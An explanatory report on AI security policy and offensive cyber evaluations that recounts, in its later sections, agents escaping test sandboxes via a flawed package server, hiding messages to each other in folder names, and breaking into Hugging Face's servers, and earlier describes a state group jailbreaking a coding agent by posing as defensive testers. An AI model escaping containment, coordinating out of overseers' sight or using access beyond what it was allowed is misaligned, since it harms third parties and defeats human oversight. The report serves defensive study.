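# Limits of security measures against highly capable AI systems, and the choices governments face beyond protection

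## What security measures do, and what changes when the AI can hack

AI security covers protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and protecting other computers from AI systems. A decade ago the field mostly studied inputs that fool image classifiers and other narrow programs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society. The field has grown because companies now give AI models access to source code, internal tools and networks, and the best models can find weaknesses in software and break in through them.

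Engineers design security measures with a particular attacker in mind. Until recently, the strongest attacker they had to consider was a well-funded team of people, usually working for a state. Measures that stop such a team may not stop an AI system that is better at breaking into computers, whether it acts on its own or someone directs it. Where those measures fail, it is largely up to governments to decide who may use such systems, what developers may build and how fast, and what to do once something has gone wrong.

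### The basic terms

A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output; a chatbot's model, for example, turns a question into an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned, stored in files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on sufficiently powerful computers without asking its developer. Some developers publish the files, which makes the model an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

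A model becomes an *agent* when it runs in a loop with tools and can act on computers over many steps. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, and tries again when they fail. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In a coding agent, it also executes the commands that the model writes. Siddik (2026) argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that, for security, what a model can do in one exchange matters less than what happens once it keeps a memory, reads material from strangers, and has passwords and network connections within reach.

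Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep programs inside it from reaching anything outside. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, gives the old example of Java applets, small programs that usually could not access the computer's files or network.

Sandboxes are software, and software has flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, such as a web browser error that an attacker has found but the browser's maker hasn't. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware. An *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control.

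### Security against whom

A defence can be called secure only against a specified kind of attacker. Security engineers call the description of that attacker a *threat model*, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides it into four parts. The attacker's position may be outside the system, inside it as a user with limited rights, or upstream, tampering with a component that the system's builders will later install. The attacker's knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to having full access. The goal may be to extract secrets, alter the system's behaviour or stop it working. Persistence is whether the attacker makes a single attempt or runs a long campaign.

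Safes are an example of this. The *Standard for Safety Burglary-Resistant Safes*, from the American testing organisation UL (2009), classifies safes by the tools a burglar uses and the surfaces the burglar attacks. A class TL-15 safe has to withstand tools at its door and front face. A class TXTL-60X6 safe has to withstand tools, torches and explosives on its door and body. The 15 and the 60 are minutes, counted only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. A TL-15 safe is therefore rated to resist certain tools at the front for 15 minutes of work, not to keep a burglar out indefinitely. Whether 15 minutes is enough depends on how soon a guard comes round.

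Computer defences also make an attack harder and slower, and give someone a chance to notice it. How much they help depends on the attacker. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing a guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

Few computer defences allow such a simple calculation. Intruders usually get past a well-designed mechanism through a mistake made in building it, rather than by trying every key, and no one can predict how long it will take to find such a mistake. To rule out a break-in, defenders would have to show that no unauthorised route exists, including routes nobody has thought of. In practice, they have relied on the search being slow and skilled searchers being rare, both of which are assumptions about human attackers.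 Detection is also less reliable than with a safe, because a burglar leaves a damaged door, while a skilled intruder may be able to erase the records of the intrusion.

Because any single measure may fail, engineers combine several. NIST defines *least privilege* as giving each user or program only the access its task requires, so a coding agent can read one project but not the payroll. *Defence in depth* means placing independent safeguards one behind another. For example, the agent runs in a sandbox, the network around the sandbox blocks unfamiliar traffic, and an alarm alerts staff if something gets through. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of these three layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same software and one flaw in it defeats them all, the chance is back to 1 in 10.

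### Three dangers and where the attacker stands

Gekker and colleagues describe three changes in AI systems that matter to security engineers. The systems have become worth stealing, they have changed how people attack other computers, and they have begun to act on their own. Each change creates a different danger, with the attacker in a different position relative to the developer's defenses.

An attacker who wants to steal a model's weights starts outside the developer's organisation. The model is the target and takes no part in the attack. A thief who runs a stolen copy avoids the filters, logs and account bans that the developer applies to its customers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which describes protection at the highest of five security levels for AI developers, covers attacks by nation states and lists insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and network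 attacks among the routes. An attacker who starts outside may therefore use a bribed employee to complete the theft from within. The defence has to keep unauthorised people away from the weights and limit what can leave the building.

Someone with an account can use a model to attack third parties without stealing its weights. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group got into a small number of them. To counter such attacks, a developer can vet its users, train the model to refuse, and watch for suspicious activity, while potential victims can repair their own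 systems. A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on private machines, so the burden of defence then falls almost entirely on the potential victims.

When the model itself is the attacker, it starts inside its operators' systems, often with access they granted for its work, so security measures have to keep it from getting out. *Containment* means keeping an AI system's actions within a boundary that its operators set. An *escape* is an action outside that boundary without permission, whether or not the model's weights leave. OpenAI's models escaped in this sense in July 2026, when they got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

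Saying that an AI system "escaped" implies nothing about its motive. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike talk of models "going rogue" because it draws attention away from the people who failed to enforce a boundary. They argue that a system pursuing an objective with no representation of what its operator intended will take any available route, including ones the operator would have forbidden. Motive makes little difference to the people designing containment, which has to hold either way. It matters more for detection, because a system that tries to hide is harder to catch than one that is merely persistent.

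Defences against theft help only partly against escape. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes a substantial overlap between the two, but its current revision contains no measures specific to an AI system with aims of its own. Gekker and colleagues explain that this gap is a problem because AI agents could overwhelm insider detection that depends on human labour. Organisations are used to having either many users with little access or a few trusted people with a lot of it, but agents have the broad access of trusted staff and can act at the scale of an outside crowd.

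The dangers can also combine. An outsider who plants instructions in a document that an agent will read can use a capable agent that already has access to the system. An agent with access to its own weights could, in principle, steal them itself.

### Why a better hacker strains every defence

Delaying an attacker helps only if defenders respond before the delay ends. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to break open is enough if a guard passes every ten. A security team may need hours to read an alert, confirm it and decide whether to disconnect a server that customers are using. By then, an AI agent that moves from initial access to stolen passwords in minutes has finished. Siddik treats speed as a property that can worsen every other weakness. Siddik also notes that there is no common measure of how fast attack and defence run, and defenders can automate too, so a lasting advantage for attackers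 is plausible but unmeasured.

Most of the cost of an attack used to be the cost of skilled people, who are scarce and get tired. Gekker and colleagues observe that agents can run thousands of probes in parallel, each as capable as the last. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Copies of the same model probably share blind spots, so their attempts are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, defenders can no longer rely on attackers being short of skilled people.

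Copies can also share what they find. A human intruder may keep a good exploit secret for years, while an agent can pass one to every other agent it can reach as soon as the exploit works. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart did this before and during the July break-in, and together they achieved more than any one of them might have alone. Testing a single agent therefore underestimates what a group can break.

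Patches close known flaws, and many alarms look for known patterns, so an attack that uses a zero-day (a flaw the defenders do not know about) can get past both. Defence in depth relies on zero-days being scarce, because an attacker who needs one for every layer usually runs out. If the attacker in the earlier example can find new flaws as it needs them, and so has even odds against each layer, its chance of passing all three in a single attempt rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8.

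These effects affect all three dangers. Thieves can make more attempts to steal model weights for the same money. Customers with little hacking skill can rent a system that has a great deal. Operators who want to contain such a system must rely on computer security, at which the system is more skilled than they are.

Writing a threat model means specifying how strong the attacker is, which nobody knows for a new frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that even developers often cannot predict which capabilities a model will acquire, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. Safe-makers test against a burglar with a known set of tools, but a developer may have to choose the security measures for a frontier model before learning what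 the model can do to them.

AI agents weaken some defences less than others, partly because they have no physical presence. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent cannot plug in a USB device, follow an employee through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns observed up to then exploited familiar gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and they conclude that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. This is reassuring about ordinary attackers, but it is weaker evidence about a stronger system facing a well-kept network, because those campaigns took an easy route that was available.

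### The decisions beyond protection

All of the defences above are *protective measures*. They make a system harder to break into or out of, without limiting what developers build or who may use it. A company can adopt most of them alone, and has largely been free to decide whether to do so. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. If protective measures cannot withstand the attackers that now exist, strengthening them may not be enough, and governments face three other kinds of decisions.

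A government can require containment. For example, it might order a company to disconnect an internal model from the internet until inspectors have tested its isolation. The company could have chosen the same engineering measures itself, but it may not refuse the order. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms on which developers release models and too little on how developers run them. This is a strong point because a model can escape before it is released.

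*Restriction* means limiting who may use, build or obtain a model or the chips it needs. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Restriction reduces the number of people equipped to attack a system, but it doesn't make the system itself more secure, and it can deprive defenders of the same tools.

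*Coordination* covers matters that no company or state can settle alone. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, under which a state that hosts frontier developers would commit to keeping other countries supplied. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Pacing agreements would require much more of the parties, since each would have to trust or verify that the others had slowed too.

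These decisions still depend on protective measures. A licensing rule cannot control what a thief does with stolen weights, and an order to disconnect a model succeeds only if the measures that isolate it are effective.

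## How good AI systems are at attacking computers

Testers measure the offensive skill of AI systems in three main ways. They set single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. They put an agent into a simulated company network and see how far it gets. They also have agents look for unknown flaws in software that people use. Scores on all three rose so fast during 2026 that some tests no longer distinguish between the best models. Most of the tests have no defender who notices the attack and responds, so the results are much more informative about how well machines resist attack than about whether a staffed organisation would stop the intruder.

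### What the tests measure

Many single tasks take the form of capture-the-flag contests, in which a competitor breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The flag gives a clear pass or fail, and testers can easily repeat the task. But each task tests a skill in isolation and always has a solution, which an attacker can't count on with a real system.

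The benchmark ExploitBench is narrower still. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model receives a flaw and has to produce a working exploit for it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can find flaws. Benchmarks like this also become less informative as they age. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned something about the older ones in training, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. On ExploitGym, a separate exploitation test, the same model scored 42.4 per cent.

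Real intrusions chain many steps together. A *cyber range* tests whether an AI agent can do this in a simulated network of several machines, where it has to find its own way. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across four sections of a corporate network and around 20 machines. The agent starts without a password and must reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI acknowledges that the range is easier than a real network because it has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and does not penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm.

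Nobody planted the flaws in real software, so tests on it avoid the suspicion that the testers made the flaws too easy to find. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. A report that an AI system found ten flaws doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts and the number of flaws missed.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. In AISI's tests, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

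Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level single tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch. These differences are too small to establish which model is better. AISI's first report had put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent on expert-level tasks, so a gap of three points is small. Ten attempts are also very few, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

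It matters more that a second developer got there so soon. AISI suggested that offensive skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) note in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. If that is right, a company that sets out to build a better coding agent should expect to get a better hacker as well. Nor does it take a new product. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a newer saved version of the same model) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

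Sceptics still had a reasonable case that spring. The research group Epoch AI records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence about how people used the model than about what it could do, because use also depends on safeguards and on how quickly attackers change their habits. AISI itself raised a better objection, that the ranges had no real defences.

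AISI then built a range with defences, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and protective software runs on the computers. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no hints.

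AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above roughly 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage; its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

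*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out many caveats to this result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so a customer would not get the same behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards on cyber assistance. The systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 on, and one group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions made the attack easier by an unknown amount.

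It is less clear whether the other differences from a real company make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Cloud services might have added obstacles, but intruders usually look for careless users and old machines.

The largest gap is that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to alerts. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for a competent team to disconnect a server, if something alerts them. Zero Energy shows that good configuration alone no longer keeps such a model out of a small network, but it doesn't show whether good configuration and an attentive security team together would.

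### Unknown flaws in real software

Results on real software are more mixed. In a test called FrontierCyber, the company Irregular gives models real software and hardware and a specific security goal. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels apparently do not quite match how hard the challenges are for models.

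Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tests AI models separately on finding flaws and on carrying out attacks. It scores both using network traffic and machine logs rather than the models' own reports. The flaw-finding test uses compiled programs without source code. Models scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large production library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

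A model can repeatedly fail to find the one particular flaw Booz Allen asked for and still be dangerous, because an attacker searching a browser can use any flaw that works, and large programs have many. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra, working autonomously, found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets.

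Performance on planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to performance on real ones, at least near the top of the scale. But attacks don't always require high skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

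### How much of the skill is in the harness

Every score in these tests reflects both the model and its harness. Riegler and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute Simula, tried to separate the effects of the two. They used a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, along with safe code meant to fool a simple keyword scan. The model had only 1.2 billion parameters (another name for weights), few enough to run on a laptop. They built a pipeline around it in which copies of the model read the code in different roles and conventional software matched patterns typical of known kinds of flaw. A testing tool also ran the program on awkward inputs made by hand and checked for memory errors.

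The full pipeline found all 9 flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers switched off the hand-made parts, the model failed to write an input that triggered any of the 9 flaws in the running program. When it only had to point to the right place in the code, it found 2 of the 9, and it named the type of flaw correctly for just one. Even in the full pipeline, the only find credited to the model was one that another component had already made. The system can fairly be described as a conventional flaw-finder with a small language model attached.

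Riegler and colleagues state the study's limits. They tuned the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score predicts little about other programs. An early version reported a false 100 per cent because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. They tested only one size of model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have closed the gap unaided. They don't claim that harnesses matter more than models.

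The same paper describes AgentFlow, which treats the harness itself as a program and uses an automatic optimiser to propose changes to it. Using an open-weight model that runs 32 billion parameters at a time, AgentFlow searched a production web browser and found ten zero-days. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which is far more computing power than a hobbyist would normally have. The ten finds alone don't show how many the same model would have made with a plain harness.

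A different AgentFlow result is better evidence on that point. The same model scored anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent on 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used. Those tasks cover computer work in general, so the range may not apply to attacks. Zero Energy shows that the model matters a great deal too, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through a network that its successors got through every time.

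A developer's own test therefore gives a lower bound on what its model can do. Someone with a better harness, or more money to spend on each attempt, may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues accept that withholding the best models still stops the typical attacker, who lacks the expertise to build a good harness. They argue that it does not stop states and organised criminals, who can hire that expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once it is published. They are surely right about states. Against small-time criminals, withholding the best models is effective only until someone publishes a harness that works on more than one practice program.

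### What "outperforms humans" means

AI could outperform people at hacking by being faster, cheaper or more reliable, or by succeeding where the best of them fail. The evidence is strongest for speed on self-contained tasks. Digital Today reports that in AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times faster, and even if AISI overestimated the human time fivefold, it would still be about 14 times faster. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, and each would take an expert at least 8 hours. The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It has few timings for the six longest.

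AI systems also have an advantage in volume because many copies can run at once. This advantage doesn't depend on the model being better than a specialist at any one flaw. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month of autumn 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though his remark doesn't make clear how many of those vulnerabilities were found with AI.

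AI systems are clearly cheaper than human experts at attacking whole networks, but it is not clear that they are more skilled. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network for $168, which would probably pay for an hour or so of a skilled consultant's time. Showing that it is a better intruder than a good human team would require sending such a team into the same network and comparing the results.

The models do not yet dominate the hardest searches for flaws. They failed the unsolved Elite challenges, and the zero result from Booz Allen is also a failure, but these results show that people are better only if people succeed at the same tasks. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly. Its published range results don't measure stealth against defenders who respond, attacks on large networks that depend on the cloud, or campaigns that last for months. A state's best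 hacking teams need those skills most, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI has overtaken them.

### How fast the measures are rising

AISI tracks progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. At the faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year.

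Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend. Leaving out any one of the earlier models changes the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research non-profit METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI lacks tasks that take an expert longer than 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 already solved nearly everything of that length. They did this even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, to keep results comparable over time. By comparison, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

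This suite therefore can't provide a reliable doubling time for the models of late 2026. Ranges are a cruder measure because each one is different, but they show clear improvement. In April the best model got through a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and in November a newer one got through a hardened network in 12 of 12. Costs are falling too. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and its successor cut both by more than 60 per cent.

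Open-weight models are some months behind. In July the British and American governments' testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's early ones. On one of them Kimi finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither completed Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the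 tasks, and AISI needed no trick to make it comply.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in offensive skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It judges that the gap has broadly held since. If the gap continues to hold, an open-weight model as capable as the GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested in November 2026 would appear between March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, but it is the best available estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that capable.

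## Isolating a model, and how isolation failed in 2026

To measure how well a model breaks into computers, testers have to let it try, and they rely on an isolated environment to contain the attack. This isolation failed several times in 2026. In most of these cases, the model could reach the internet because someone had left a connection open, by mistake or on purpose. In the most serious case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

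### The layers, and why they have openings

An agent's model weights normally run on servers with specialised chips, while the commands the model writes run in a sandbox, usually on another machine. The harness passes text between the two. An agent can therefore break out of its sandbox while its weights stay on the original servers. Its commands then affect computers that its operators never meant it to touch.

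The lightest common sandbox is a *container*, which gives a program its own files and its own view of the network. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container take over the machine and every other container on it. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. To escape, a program usually has to defeat that operating system and then the software that imitates the computer, which exposes much less to attack than a kernel does. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which is a drawback for a developer running tens of thousands of agents at a time.

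A *network filter* sits outside the sandbox and decides which connections may leave. A strict filter blocks everything except connections to a short list of approved destinations. It can check a connection's destination far more easily than its purpose, so it works only if every approved destination is safe. Machines behind an *air gap* have no network connection to the outside, and people carry data in and out by hand. An air gap can still fail. Investigators believe that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and came to light in 2010, got in on a removable drive.

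A completely sealed agent is useless, because a coding agent needs software packages, a research agent needs web pages, and somebody has to take the result out and use it. In its technical report on the July break-in, OpenAI describes a compromise that looked sensible. Its sandboxes could not contact public software sites, but they could request packages from an internal server, which fetched and stored copies. This let agents install what they needed with little direct contact with the outside, but it also connected every sandbox to a machine that could reach the internet.

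### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or hide it in output that it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.

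The hardest routes to close are *covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy computation and idling from one second to the next, and another program on the same machine can detect the slowdowns and decode the pattern as ones and zeros. At one bit per second, such a channel carries about 10,800 characters a day, enough for many passwords.

Lampson saw that total isolation solves the problem if the program can't call any other program. If it can, every program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. OpenAI's package server was neither, because it had flaws and was connected to the internet.

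Lampson was concerned with secrets leaking out. The operator of an AI agent also has to worry about actions, because a command that reaches a stranger's server can do damage even if it carries nothing confidential. Some channels also run between sandboxes rather than out of them. OpenAI reports that after it wiped one improvised message board, its agents built another by writing messages into folder names on the package server. Lampson would probably have classified this as a storage channel rather than a covert one, since folders exist to store things. But nobody was watching the folder names, because nobody had thought that separate tests could use them to communicate.

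### What the layers add up to

Engineers respond to the confinement problem by layering defenses, which in theory gives very strong protection. Suppose a container, a virtual machine and a network filter each fail in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

But developers do many runs, and across 100,000 of them the chance of at least one complete failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. That number of runs is realistic, since a single review of cybersecurity tests covered 141,006, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

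If all three layers also share one weakness, such as a flawed service that every sandbox is allowed to use, and it causes a failure in 1 run out of 1,000, the operator should expect about 100 failures over 100,000 runs. The chance of having none is less than 1 in 10^43. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 700 runs, compared with about 700,000 for the three independent layers alone.

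Testing is unlikely to reveal that the one-in-a-million figure is wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure. In practice testers can measure each layer's failure rate separately and multiply the rates, but the result is accurate only if the layers fail independently.

That assumption suits accidents such as hardware faults better than it suits agents, because an agent that meets a barrier tries something else and can look for the route that crosses the fewest layers. Runs also stop being independent once agents can leave each other notes. In the illustration, an agent first discovers the shared weakness after about 1,000 runs on average. If every later agent can read about it and nobody repairs it, the remaining 99,000 runs can all get out, compared with a hundred escapes if the runs were independent.

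### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The trouble at OpenAI started with tasks that agents had no legitimate way to complete. On 8 May a training run gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but no internet access. According to OpenAI, the agent tried to get out through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the people who handled the later security incident did not know how much it mattered.

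On 26 June, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, gained administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took the server down on 4 July.

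OpenAI then found the intrusion, took the server offline and rebuilt it. It withdrew the password that all the sandboxes had shared and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again. On 9 July one of them took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the outside. The network filter blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package server, which the filter allowed it to reach.

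Other agents had begun to look for material about their tests on Hugging Face, and on 10 July one found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They went from initial access on one server to control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

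Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the break-in.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, because of unusual activity inside the company's research network. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took over a group of the company's research machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI connected its findings to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

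Agents had thus been on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, which came 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Isolation gives people time to react. In this case it gave them a fair amount, but they reacted too late to help Hugging Face.

OpenAI's main technical lesson is that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". For example, the flawed package server undid several layers of security at once, because besides storing software, it connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and provided a way around the network filter.

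OpenAI now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers and blocks even indirect access to the live internet. It also regularly has its own models attack the sandboxes, because a change elsewhere in the network can open a gap in a system that passed its last inspection.

These are good measures, but they address the engineering failure better than the human one. On 27 June the responders had the essential facts and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved this monitoring with the incident in mind, so a different kind of escape would be a fairer test.

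### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

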